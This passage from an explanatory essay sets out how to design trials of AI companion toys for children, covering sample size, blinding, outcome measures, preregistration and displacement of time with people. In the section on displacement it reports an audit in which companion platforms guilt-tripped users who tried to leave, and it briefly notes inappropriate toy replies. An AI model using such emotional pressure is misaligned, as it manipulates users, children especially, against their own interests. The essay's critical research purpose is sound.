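For an effect size of 0.2, that is 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 392 children in each group. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* uses 16 instead of 15.7 as a rule of thumb, which gives 400. Because the effect size is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many children.

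That calculation assumes that researchers assign each child separately. In a school they will often assign whole classes, since children who sit together would otherwise share the toys. Classmates' scores tend to be similar, so 25 children from one class provide less information than 25 children from all over a city. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes. *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education* compiles values for academic achievement that researchers can use in planning. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, the required number of children grows by a factor of:

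1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

| Effect size to detect | Children per group, assigned one by one | Children per group, assigned by class | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 451 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,803 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,222 | 289 |

By this standard, Pip's school trial was too small. With 60 pupils in each group, it had slightly less than a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. Li and colleagues had about 99 students per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.4 but not a small advantage of Sam over journaling. Even the Chinese trial, with 2,505 children, is less powerful than it looks. If its intraclass correlation were also 0.15, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between two groups would be about 0.33 before any statistical adjustment. The trial's registry entry, *AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, 2026), leaves the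 field for the minimum detectable effect blank.

Effects in education are usually smaller than that. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, report a median effect of 0.10 on broad tests and 0.17 on narrow ones, and put the average cost of an Education Endowment Foundation trial at around £500,000. A small toy company could reasonably say it can't afford such a trial.

Adjusting for each child's score at the start reduces the number of children needed. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the number falls from 392 to about 200. A trial in homes can assign children individually, which avoids most of the clustering problem, although NIH's *Sample Size Calculators* page points out that results can also be correlated when the same staff work with many participants. A single coach who trains all the Pip families would have that effect.

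Showing that Pip is as good as a parent reading aloud takes an especially large trial. Finding no significant difference between them isn't enough, because a small trial would probably find none even if one were better. The researchers have to decide beforehand how much worse Pip could be and still count as equal, then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. If they allow a shortfall of 0.1, they need about 1,570 children in each group, even when they assign children individually.

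### How long the trial should run

Children may talk to a new toy, and so practice with it, far more in the first week than in the tenth. Because of this novelty effect, short trials can overstate the toy's benefit. In the Flourish trial, the participants were adult students earning course credit for taking part. Of those with the app, 96% used it at least once in the first two weeks, but only 76% did in the last two. Only 43% kept to the suggested two days a week throughout.

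A trial of two or three weeks is probably too short to test a companion. Guingrich and Graziano cite evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, so a two-week trial covers little more than the beginning of the relationship. It also matters when researchers measure the outcome. Li told 404 Media that people feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat, but her own trial shows that this improvement need not lead to less loneliness two weeks later.

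Some effects may take much longer to appear. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked access to AI for 625 adults who already used ChatGPT, mostly for work and other practical tasks. One group lost access for two weeks and the other for one day. The two-week group ended up less lonely than the one-day group, with an effect size of about 0.10. The difference was larger among people who had held an account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. If the effects of AI build up over months or years, researchers who give it to new users for a few weeks will miss them.

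A school term seems a sensible minimum length for a trial that tests a learning claim. Testing the children several times during the term, for example in weeks 3, 6 and 12, would show whether any gain is still growing or has already faded.

To test a developmental claim, researchers could collect the foxes at the end of the term and test the children again three months later, with no device in the room. A gain that disappears after the fox is removed could still support the claim "helps your child practice", but not "builds skills for life". Removing the fox might upset some children, and researchers should record that as a separate result.

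Adult studies have only begun to follow participants after a trial ends. Guingrich and Graziano checked four weeks after their trial whether people were still using the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues surveyed their participants two weeks after access returned and found that those who had gone without AI for two weeks were still less lonely than those who had gone without it for one day. However, only 66% of the one-day group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, so the evidence for the lasting difference is weaker than for the original one.

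Longer trials lose more participants. The basic safeguard, which Cachia and colleagues used, is to analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the product. For Pip, this means still testing the child who put the fox in a cupboard after four days. Leaving him out would limit the result to children who like Pip. In the Flourish trial, 74% of the app group and 70% of the waitlist group completed the final survey. The similar rates are reassuring, but more than a quarter of the students did not complete it.

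Chu and colleagues expect fewer than 10% of children to leave the study, mostly because they change schools, but have planned for more to leave. If different kinds of children leave each group, the researchers will give more weight to the remaining children who resemble those who left. They will also calculate how high or low the true effect could be, given who is missing. Pip's maker could do the same, but paying families to complete the last test would be cheaper.

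### Who should do the testing

A child and her parents will know whether she has been given a talking fox, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. They may expect her to improve, and a parent who has been told that a toy builds confidence will tend to notice confident behavior. Both student trials have this weakness, since the participants knew what they had been doing and rated their own loneliness.

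Researchers can blind the assessors, which means not telling the people who give and score the tests which group each child is in. An assessor who knows that a child had Pip might wait a little longer for an answer or accept a doubtful definition of "burrow". In the Chinese trial, the people who collect the surveys and supply the exam results don't know which parents received what. For Pip, a visiting tester could see each child at school, away from the toy, and ask parents and teachers not to mention it. Some children will mention it anyway, so researchers can check the blinding by asking the testers afterwards to guess each child's group. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding failed.

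A good comparator can also reduce bias from expectations. Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI for one day, partly so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of experiment. If the parents in Pip's trial believe they are helping to compare two promising ways to learn words, those given the book have less reason to expect it to fail.

### What if the model changes before the trial ends?

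Makers can object that trials are too slow for their products. The version of Flourish in the trial ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in autumn 2024, and the results are dated 2026. A company that replaces its language model every few months could argue that by the time any careful trial is published, it will no longer sell the toy that was tested.

Trials can be faster than this, which partly answers the objection. *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025), the registry entry for a trial of AI homework help in the Chinese province of Shaanxi, schedules the whole study for December 2025 to July 2026. A 12-week trial of Pip could produce results within a school year if the analysis were prepared in advance, although the follow-up after Pip is removed would take longer.

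Sims and colleagues argue that, for widely used school programs, quasi-experiments are often quicker and cheaper than randomized trials, and accurate enough. In one set of comparisons with randomized trials of the same programs, the typical bias was only 0.03 standard deviations. However, they limit this argument to programs that whole schools adopt. Selection is much harder to correct for when individual pupils or families choose for themselves, as families do with toys.

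They also suggest testing the idea behind a product in a small experiment before anyone pays for a full trial, which suits companions better. They cite an English handwriting program that was supposed to improve children's writing by making their handwriting faster. After two trials, there was no clear gain in either, and a much cheaper study of speed alone could have revealed the problem earlier. One small experiment they describe cost about £27,000. Pip's maker could start by testing whether children remember a word better when a toy asks them about it than when the toy just says it. The result might well still hold if the model changed, although it wouldn't show that the finished product works.

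For the full trial, the maker should record the companion's language model, the instructions given to the model, the memory and voice settings, and the date of every change. Ideally, it would make no changes until the trial ends, apart from urgent safety fixes. The benefit claim then applies to the version tested.

The maker would have to retest after any change that could plausibly alter what the child gets from the toy. That would include a new language model, a new long-term memory or a personality designed to keep the child talking longer, but probably not a longer battery life. Because companies can send updates over the internet, they could, with parents' consent, give the new version to a random half of households and keep the old one in the rest. Some months later, testers could check that children with the new version are doing no worse. This could sometimes replace a new trial against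 a comparison group that has no toy.

The speed objection also gives makers little support for claiming a benefit. If a toy changes so quickly that last year's evidence barely applies to it, the maker has no good evidence that this year's toy works either. That would be a reason to advertise the toy as fun rather than as good for children's development.

### Is it ethical to randomize children?

The ethical objection is more serious. Young children can't give informed consent, and a companion could plausibly harm them, for instance by saying something frightening or replacing friends. Giving one to several hundred children by random assignment can look like experimenting on them.

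Millions of children already use these toys, and nobody is comparing them with any other group. A trial would add supervision and a way to notice harm. Random assignment is fair when it is uncertain which group will do better, as it is here. If a toy is too risky to test on 400 children while researchers watch, it is too risky to sell to 400,000 without that monitoring, so a maker can't easily cite risk as a reason to avoid a trial.

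The objection does rule out some trials. Nobody should randomize children to a toy with a known serious fault, such as the inappropriate replies that Common Sense Media's testers recorded. A maker should therefore test the toy in stages. Adult testers first try to provoke bad responses, and the maker fixes what they find. A few dozen children then use the toy for a couple of weeks with a parent in the room. The large trial begins only if that goes well.

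Stopping rules, written before the first child gets a toy, set out what would end the trial early. That might be a single confirmed case of the toy encouraging a child to hurt herself, or a clear rise in sleep problems or distress compared with the other group. An independent board should make these decisions, since the maker has a financial stake in the result. The board can act on fairly weak evidence of harm but should require strong evidence to stop early for success. If it checked the results five times and declared the toy effective at the first significant gain, a useless toy would have about a 14% chance of passing instead of the usual 5% or less. Chu and colleagues name more conflict between parents and children and more stress on parents as possible unintended consequences, and they say that any evidence of harm would count against expanding the program.

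Some designs also expose fewer children to something new. Researchers could recruit only families who had already decided to buy the toy and randomly ask half to wait. This is the main ethical advantage of a waitlist, but once the waiting children get their toys, no comparison group remains for a long follow-up. Researchers could also copy Zhao and colleagues and ask families who already own a companion to put it away for a few weeks. That exposes no new children, but a child who loves her toy fox may find it hard, and the families who agree may not be typical. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

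Even a careful trial can miss rare harms. If none of the 400 children with the toy suffers a particular serious harm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 3 in 400. At that rate, 750 of every 100,000 children who own the toy would be harmed. A maker that has passed every stage would therefore still need to collect reports of harm after the toy goes on sale.

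## Which outcomes count as development?

A trial can have a fair comparator, enough children and blinded testers, and still measure something that has little to do with development. Pip's maker could count the minutes children spend talking to the fox, ask whether they like it, quiz them through it, or send a tester to their school a term later. Each of these would produce a number for the box, but a parent could conclude very different things from them. Take one word, "burrow", that Pip is supposed to teach:

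| Outcome | What it would look like | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use and enjoyment | The child talks to Pip every day and says she loves it. | Whether she has learned anything |
| Performance with the device | She gives the right answer when Pip asks where rabbits live. | Whether Pip's hints did the work |
| Performance without it | With Pip in another room, she picks out the burrow from four pictures. | Whether she ever uses the word |
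| Transfer to people | She tells her grandmother that the rabbit went down its burrow. | Whether this will last |
| Persistence | Three months after Pip has gone, she still uses the word. | Whether Pip had other, less welcome effects |

The order reflects how strongly each result indicates lasting change in the child, not its value to a family. Persistence is a slightly different kind of outcome, since researchers could check any of the others again after three months.

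### Why preference is not benefit

Makers have plenty of data on use and enjoyment, because a connected toy can log every conversation and happy parents leave reviews. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied preference more carefully. They had 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot talks like a friend and says it cares and will always listen. The other is also kind, but mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what usually helps in groups. The researchers matched the conversations for length and tried to match the advice.

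Among the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 13.8% preferred the other and 19.4% liked both equally. These percentages leave out 31 adolescents who weren't sure or didn't want to chat with either one. With them included, about 60% preferred the friend-like chatbot. Parents also preferred it, but less strongly (53.4% against 28.8%).

The adolescents also rated the friend-like chatbot as more human-like, likable and trustworthy, and as emotionally closer. Helpfulness was the only rating that came close to measuring a benefit, and its difference wasn't significant (p = 0.082). Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but it's safer to say the study didn't settle the question. The friend-like chatbot averaged 4.29 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other 3.88, a wider gap than the statistically significant one for trust.

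Nobody in the experiment chatted with either chatbot, so it can't show how either would affect a teenager. But even a preference formed over months of use would be poor evidence of benefit. The adolescents who preferred the friend-like style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the other style, and their parents reported worse family relationships. They scored 51.3 on an anxiety scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, compared with 44.9 for the other group. Presumably a chatbot that says it cares appeals most to people who feel they don't get enough care. They could like it just as much whether it helped them or made them less likely to look for care elsewhere.

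Low use is more informative than high use about whether an AI companion benefits development. Children can't learn from a companion they won't use, so if they lose interest within a week, that counts against the maker's claim of benefit. Heavy use doesn't support the claim by itself, because children can use a companion often without learning from it.

### Practice with AI and exams without it

An experiment in school mathematics shows how much students' performance with a device can differ from their performance without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without help. For practice, some classes used GPT Base, a chatbot much like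 ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which the researchers had set up with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their notes and textbooks.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the books-only group, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group. A company with only the practice scores could have advertised both products as successful, although neither taught students more than books alone did. Asking the students wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less.

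The researchers' explanation, that students relied on GPT Base for answers, is plausible and fits the better exam results with GPT Tutor. But the study covered only teenagers at one school, and both chatbots ran on GPT-4, now an old model. A better tutor might well raise exam scores.

An AI companion helps young children in less obvious ways than by giving answers. When a five-year-old tells a story to Pip, a fox companion, it asks what happened next, supplies a missing word and keeps responding for as long as she talks. Her stories will probably be longer with this help than without it, so a recording of one doesn't show whether she has become a better storyteller. To find that out, a researcher has to listen to her tell a story to a stranger who only nods.

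### Tests built around the product

Testing children without Pip, the fox companion, in the room adds little evidence of development if Pip's maker writes a test of 20 words that only the children who used Pip have practiced.

In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden call a test treatment-inherent if it covers material that only the treatment group was taught. For example, students who take Latin will do far better on a Latin test than students who don't, but this shows only that they learned some Latin. If the argument for teaching Latin is that it improves English vocabulary, researchers have to test English vocabulary, which is fair to both groups.

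Slavin and Madden identified studies in What Works Clearinghouse reviews from 2008 that had used treatment-inherent tests. In mathematics, the average effect size was 0.45 on those tests and −0.03 on independent ones. In beginning reading, it was 0.51 and 0.06. One study tested Daisy Quest, a program that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. The program's effect size was 0.85 when the comparison group used drawing and math software, but −0.46 on the same measures when the comparison group learned the same skills from a teacher.

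They also give rules for spotting an unfair test, two of which a careless companion maker could break. A standardized test can be unfair if only one group has been taught the skill it covers. A test is also unfair if it uses an unusual way of answering that only one group has practiced. If Pip asked the test questions, the test would break the second rule, because only the Pip group would have had 12 weeks of practice at answering a talking fox.

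Larger studies also find this gap, though it is usually smaller. *Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (Wolf and Harbatkin, 2023) sorted the measures in clearinghouse studies by whether the people who wrote them had a potential stake in the program. The sample covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral. Effects were larger on tests written by people with a stake, and neither study quality nor the type of program explained the difference. The two kinds of test also measured largely different things. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations within the same study. This figure is the most convincing because it compares the two kinds of test in the same program and trial.

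The evidence closest to AI companions comes from studies of educational apps for children aged about 3 to 9. *Measures Matter* (Kim, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) combined 285 effect sizes from 36 studies and found an average effect of 0.31. Its model predicted an effect of 0.43 on researcher-written tests and 0.17 on standardized tests. That gap comes mostly from comparing different studies. Within studies that used both kinds of test, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant, so other differences between the studies may explain part of it.

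The predicted effect also depended on the type of skill. It was 0.31 for constrained skills, such as knowing letters or counting, which have a ceiling that most children reach, and 0.14 for unconstrained skills, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension. A maker that advertises "builds vocabulary" should therefore expect an effect closer to 0.14. In addition, 33 of the 36 studies took place in schools, where adults keep children on task.

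*Measures Still Matter* (Gilbert, Young and Kim, 2026) repeated the analysis with 141 studies and 841 effect sizes. The average effect rose to 0.40, and both patterns held. Effects were also smaller in randomized trials and in larger studies, which is a reason to discount the average a little. *The Effects of Educational Technology Interventions on Literacy in Elementary School*, a review of 119 studies, found an average effect of 0.30 on language comprehension, but 0.12 when it counted only standardized measures.

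### What explains the gap

A program can raise test scores by improving the ability the test is meant to measure, and children should then do better on any good test of that ability. It can also raise scores by helping children with particular questions, but that gain may disappear when someone else writes the questions. *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) presents a statistical test to distinguish these two effects, using children's answers to each question instead of their total scores.

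It is uncertain how much of the gap between researcher-made and independent tests comes from effects on particular questions. In a summary of the research, Halpin reports average effects of 0.30 on researcher-made tests and 0.05 on independent ones, and attributes 68% of the difference to effects on particular questions. Gilbert and Soland analyzed 54 outcomes from 32 trials and found a gap of 0.14. The gap fell only to 0.12 when they accounted for how much the effect varied between questions, which means this variation explained about 15% of it. The two analyses used different methods and sets of trials, so I would not expect the percentages to match exactly, but they are far apart.

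On one vocabulary test in their collection, the program's effect was about 0.5 standard deviations overall but more than 3 on the word "settle", which the program reportedly hadn't taught directly. A maker that includes such a word in its test can report a larger effect without cheating.

There is a reasonable case for tests written by the maker. An independent vocabulary test might not contain any of the words Pip teaches, and could miss a real gain of 20 words. HuffPost reports that Evidence for ESSA leaves out researcher- and developer-made measures altogether, which is sensible for a public rating but would be wasteful in a trial. Pip's maker could use both kinds. Its own test could support "teaches 20 new words", while "builds vocabulary" would need a gain on the independent one. (Who pays for the trial matters too: Wolf (2020) found effects 1.7 times as large in studies that developers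 ran or funded.)

### Why effect sizes from different tests don't compare

Dividing by the standard deviation puts different tests on one scale less well than most readers assume. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examined 197 studies of education programs in low- and middle-income countries. Some measured reading speed in correct words per minute, which means the same thing everywhere, but one extra word per minute equaled 0.03 standard deviations in one study and 0.55 in another.

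An effect size is the gain divided by the standard deviation of scores, which depends on which children take the test. When few of them can read, most scores are near zero, so the standard deviation is small and a tiny gain produces a large effect size. A program in Yemen raised reading speed by 2.5 words per minute, an effect size of 1.12. Out of 85 results, it ranked 5th by effect size but 58th by words gained.

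Pip's maker could produce the same distortion by accident if it tested only five-year-olds from one school, whose scores would be unusually close together. Rossiter and colleagues propose reporting the plain gain and the spread of scores next to the effect size, which would let a parent read that "children with Pip knew three more words out of 60". Only 23% of the published papers they checked reported both kinds of effect. By their argument, the averages for educational apps are also less precise than they look, because they combine many tests with different spreads.

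### Four established measures

No single test covers everything that makers claim, but researchers already have usable measures for the most common claims:

| Claim | Measure | Who answers | Ages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test | The child, by pointing to one of four pictures | 2½ to adult | Covers the words a child understands, not how she talks |
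| Social skill | PROMIS Peer Relationships, parent form | A parent | 5 to 17 | Covers friendships, which also depend on other children |
| Emotion regulation | Emotion Regulation Checklist | A parent or teacher | About 6 to 12 | Adults see behavior, so they can miss a quiet child's distress |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | The young person | About 12 and up | Too old for the children who use talking toys |

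Kim, Xie and Yang used a PROMIS questionnaire from the US National Institutes of Health, on which parents rate whether their child has friends who care, feels included and gets along with others. To measure isolation, the researchers gave the adolescents a questionnaire designed for adults, and justified this by its similarity to the UCLA scale, which others have used with children as young as 12. The maker of a toy for five-year-olds would need a different measure, probably a short spoken interview.

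Teachers who don't know which children have the toy are better judges than hopeful parents, and direct observation is better still. Researchers could give a box of building blocks to two children who have never met, film them for ten minutes, and have a blinded assessor count how often they take turns, ask each other questions or quarrel. This would measure transfer much more directly than any questionnaire, although ten minutes with a stranger may not resemble an ordinary school day. The time children spend with people is a separate outcome with its own measurement problems.

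### The cost of measuring everything

With so many measures available, a maker may be tempted to use them all. Each test at the usual 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing when the toy does nothing. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About half of such false results would make the toy look harmful, but the chance of at least one false *gain* is still about 40%, compared with 22% for ten outcomes. Real outcomes tend to be related, so the true chances would usually be lower but still well above what the 5% level suggests.

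Several of the 20 tests could measure the same outcome. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge the quality of medical trials, includes guidance on trials that measure one outcome with several scales or at several times. If the researchers report only some of the results, there is a high risk that they chose the favorable ones. Using two loneliness scales at weeks 3, 6 and 12 would give Pip's maker six chances to get a result it could publicize.

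A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result would have to reach p < 0.0025, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%. But the trial would then need about 750 children in each group, instead of 392, to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

### Choosing the main outcome in advance

A simpler approach is to pick one primary outcome and preregister it, which means publishing the outcomes and the analysis plan before seeing the data. Pip's maker might register this: "The primary outcome is the Peabody score at week 12, adjusted for the score at the start, in all children as assigned." The maker could still measure 19 other outcomes, but it would have to present them as secondary, and an unexpected gain in one of them would be a reason to run another trial.

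The registration has to specify the test, the week of testing and the children included. If it says only "language development", the maker can choose all three after seeing which combination looks best. Readers also have to compare the finished report with the registration, because registering a study doesn't prevent a company from presenting a secondary outcome as the main result.

Preregistration is less reliable when the data already exist, as they do for a toy company with two years of conversation logs. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that it can then be hard to know whether researchers registered their plan before or after first looking at the data. The paper recommends analyzing every outcome in the same way and reporting all the results together, including the null ones. For Pip, a table of all 20 results would show readers that only one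 was a significant gain.

A registered outcome can still be weak. Kim, Xie and Yang preregistered their experiment, which makes its results on preference more credible but doesn't make preference a benefit. Similarly, a maker could register a test of its own 20 words, pass it honestly and still have no evidence about vocabulary in general.

### Why harms belong on the list

A trial that measures only vocabulary can't show whether the toy made bedtimes harder. Kim, Gilbert and colleagues knew of no app study that had linked children's actual engagement to a wider set of outcomes, and they called for research on possible social, emotional and attentional harms. Companions need this research even more because they encourage attachment. Kim, Xie and Yang cite adult users of companion apps who worry about becoming dependent or feeling more cut off from people.

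Some harms look like benefits when researchers measure them only with the device present. Suppose a child who used to have long tantrums now calms down within two minutes if she can talk to Pip, her AI companion. If she also calms down faster at school, without Pip, she may have learned something about managing her feelings. But if she has become harder to console without Pip than she used to be, her calming down quickly with it was an early sign of dependence.

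Researchers would have to define dependence before the trial starts. Regularly refusing to play, eat or sleep without the toy might count, but wanting it at bedtime shouldn't, because many children want a favorite toy then. Parents could record distress at removal by keeping a short diary of sleep, crying and requests for the toy in the two weeks after the researchers collect it. Losing any loved toy can upset a child, so the fairest comparison is with children who have to give back an ordinary plush fox.

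As with the stopping rules, harms should require weaker evidence than benefits, so they shouldn't have to meet the strict threshold for multiple tests. The plan could instead list a few harms separately and state how large an increase in each would prompt a closer look. A false alarm might mean the maker has to run a follow-up study, while a missed harm could affect every child who gets the toy.

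## Does the companion replace time with people, and how can that be measured?

A child can learn new words from Pip and still lose out if she talks to the fox when she would otherwise have talked to her parents or friends. Researchers call this displacement. She may lose time with people, as when she stays in her room with Pip instead of playing next door, or only conversation, as when she sits beside her father on the sofa and talks to Pip.

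You can't tell from Pip's usage log whether Pip is replacing time with people. Suppose the log records 40 minutes of talk a day. Without Pip, the child might have spent that time with a parent, or alone because nobody was free. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago notes that companies market AI toys as a better alternative to screens, which assumes that the toys replace screen time. Pip could even increase the child's contact with people, for example by teaching her a joke to try on her brother.

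The toy's design probably affects whether it replaces time with people. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe two children, aged 5 and 6, with an AI plush toy they had named Gremmy. When its battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger but didn't suggest asking an adult, and the child began searching the house. Shah and Murphy-Reuter recommend that makers use moments like this to send the child to a trusted adult.

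### What a turn with a machine would have to be worth

Take an evening session in which a child has 60 conversational turns with Pip. A turn is a short exchange. In *The Brain and Early Experience Study*, a research protocol, software counts one when one person speaks and the other responds within five seconds. Suppose that without Pip, the child would have had 50 more turns with a parent that evening. Her total has gone up by 10, so the maker could truthfully say that she talks more. Whether she is better off depends on how much a turn with Pip is worth. If a turn with a parent counts as 1 and a turn with Pip counts as w, her net gain is:

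60w − 50

This is positive only if w is greater than 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83. The fox would have to be nearly as good a conversation partner as her parent. The threshold changes a lot with the number of turns lost:

| What Pip's 60 turns do | Change in turns with a parent | A turn with Pip must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Replace most of the talk over dinner | −50 | 0.83 |
| Replace some talk and some television | −15 | 0.25 |
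| Fill an hour when nobody was free | 0 | 0 |
| Give the child a story to tell afterwards | +10 | No minimum, unless the turns do harm |

Nobody has measured w, and it probably differs between outcomes. A turn with Pip might be worth almost as much as a turn with a parent for learning what "burrow" means, but nothing for learning to make up after a quarrel, because, as Shah and Murphy-Reuter point out, an AI has no hurt feelings and no needs of its own to negotiate. Li and colleagues found that texting a peer helped with students' loneliness but texting a chatbot did not, which hints that w is low for that outcome.

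A good trial accounts for some of the effects of losing time with people. If Pip reduces a child's talk with her parents and this slows her vocabulary growth, her vocabulary score at the end of the trial will already include that loss. But the score won't include any effect on her friendships, or on her language two years later, so researchers also need to measure her contact with people directly.

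### Experiments with adults

So far, the experimental evidence on companions and human contact comes from adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the 11 researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Participants answered questions about their social contact, including with family and friends.

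In a chatbot study by Fang and colleagues, participants reported slightly less contact with people at the end than at the start. The chatbot may not have caused this, because every group used one and there was no group without it for comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain the change. Their design is better suited to comparing one kind of chatbot with another. After adjustment for time spent chatting, participants who used the expressive voice reported slightly more human contact than those who used text, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

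Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day had less contact with people at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their contact at the start (p < 0.0001). Although the trial was randomized, this result is only a correlation, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. It therefore doesn't prove that heavy use causes people to socialize less. For example, someone whose best friend moved away in the second week would have had fewer people to see and more time for the chatbot, and adjusting for contact at the start can't correct for a change that came later. The link was also small, and Guingrich and Graziano suggest that it may reflect only minor changes in behavior.

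To test displacement experimentally, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use, for instance by giving one group ten minutes a day and another an hour. Zhao and colleagues came closest by cutting off adults' access to AI, which increased their social interaction. That is some evidence of displacement, though not by companions. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. That is too little to displace much time with people, so the trial is weak evidence about a child who talks to a toy all afternoon.

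Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika included a group that played word games instead of using a chatbot, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. But participants rated the effect on their relationships themselves, and the trial didn't count conversations or hours with other people. Much of the social health questionnaire measures how people feel about their friendships and relationships, and someone could be content with these while seeing friends less often. The analysis also covered only the 155 people who finished, which was enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.45 but not a small loss.

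The comparison group causes a further problem because both groups had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their activity. If both activities took equal time away from family, the trial would find no difference in family time between the groups. A trial of displacement therefore needs a group that carries on as usual, even if another group gets a rival activity.

In Guingrich and Graziano's study, Replika users at first reported a stronger desire to connect than word-game players, but this result doesn't show whether they went out and saw anyone. After a week, the Replika users averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the study. The scale measures whether people want someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Replika users might have scored higher because the chatbot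 had made them more sociable, or because it had left them wanting something better.

These results may not carry over to children. Adults who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive, and Common Sense Media warns that young children can't reliably tell AI from real people. If the same pattern held for children, a toy's social effects on them, good or bad, could be larger than a chatbot's effects on adults.

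*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that a companion can also displace friends by taking up a person's wish to look after someone. Researchers usually assume that displacement happens because a companion satisfies the need for company or is easier to deal with than friends. The caregiving explanation seems especially relevant to toys. A child who believes that Pip the fox will be sad might stay in with it when a friend comes to the door. In an audit of five major companion platforms, all of them used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for an AI will be more likely to let it replace human contact. Researchers could test this by asking children whether they worry about the toy when they leave it.

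### What earlier toys and screens did to family talk

For young children, the closest experimental evidence comes from older electronic toys. Anna Sosa, a speech and language researcher at Northern Arizona University, studied 26 parents playing at home with their babies, who were 10 to 16 months old. UMass Medical School's *Type of toy and quantity and quality of parent infant communication* (2016) reports that each pair had two 15-minute sessions with electronic toys, two with traditional toys and two with books, while a small device recorded their speech. Because every pair used all three, the comparison was not skewed by some families being more talkative than others.

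Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the traditional toys and 67 with the books. Over 15 minutes, that is about 400 fewer words with electronic toys than with books. Parents also responded to their babies less often with the electronic toys. *Ask a Scientist* (Mongeau, 2016), an interview with Sosa, says the main effect of talking toys is that parents talk less.

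The parents were there throughout, so a record of time spent together would not have shown that the toys reduced conversation between parent and child. Pip might also reduce it, but unlike Sosa's toys, Pip can answer. This gives the child something else to talk to, but may also give the parent less reason to join in. The experiment can't show which effect matters more, and the babies in it were much younger than most companion users.

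Electronic toys can affect a child's own speech too. *Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* reports that autistic children and typically developing children of the same age both talked less, and used fewer different words, with electronic toys than with traditional ones. The toys' songs and noises often interrupted them. *Dyadic Interactions, Communication and Regulation Skills* reports a similar pattern when toddlers and their caregivers in Buenos Aires played with a phone.

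Studies with wearable recorders cover whole days instead of short play sessions. *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024) followed 220 Australian families. Every six months between the ages of 1 and 3, each child wore a recorder in a T-shirt pocket for a day. At age 3, the children averaged 734 conversational turns a day with adults. Each extra minute of screen time was associated with 1.1 fewer turns. At that rate, 45 minutes of screen time would be associated with about 50 fewer turns, the same loss as in the example above.

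However, this is another correlation, and it depends heavily on the statistical model. At age 3, the link between screen time and turns was significant only after Brushe and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the mother's education, the parent's distress and the number of other children at home. They also describe a 2009 study that compared each child's days of heavy television with the same child's lighter days. The children had fewer turns on the heavy days, which stable differences between families can't explain. Something else about those days still could, since a parent with a migraine, for example, may both talk less and leave the television on.

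### What teenagers and parents report

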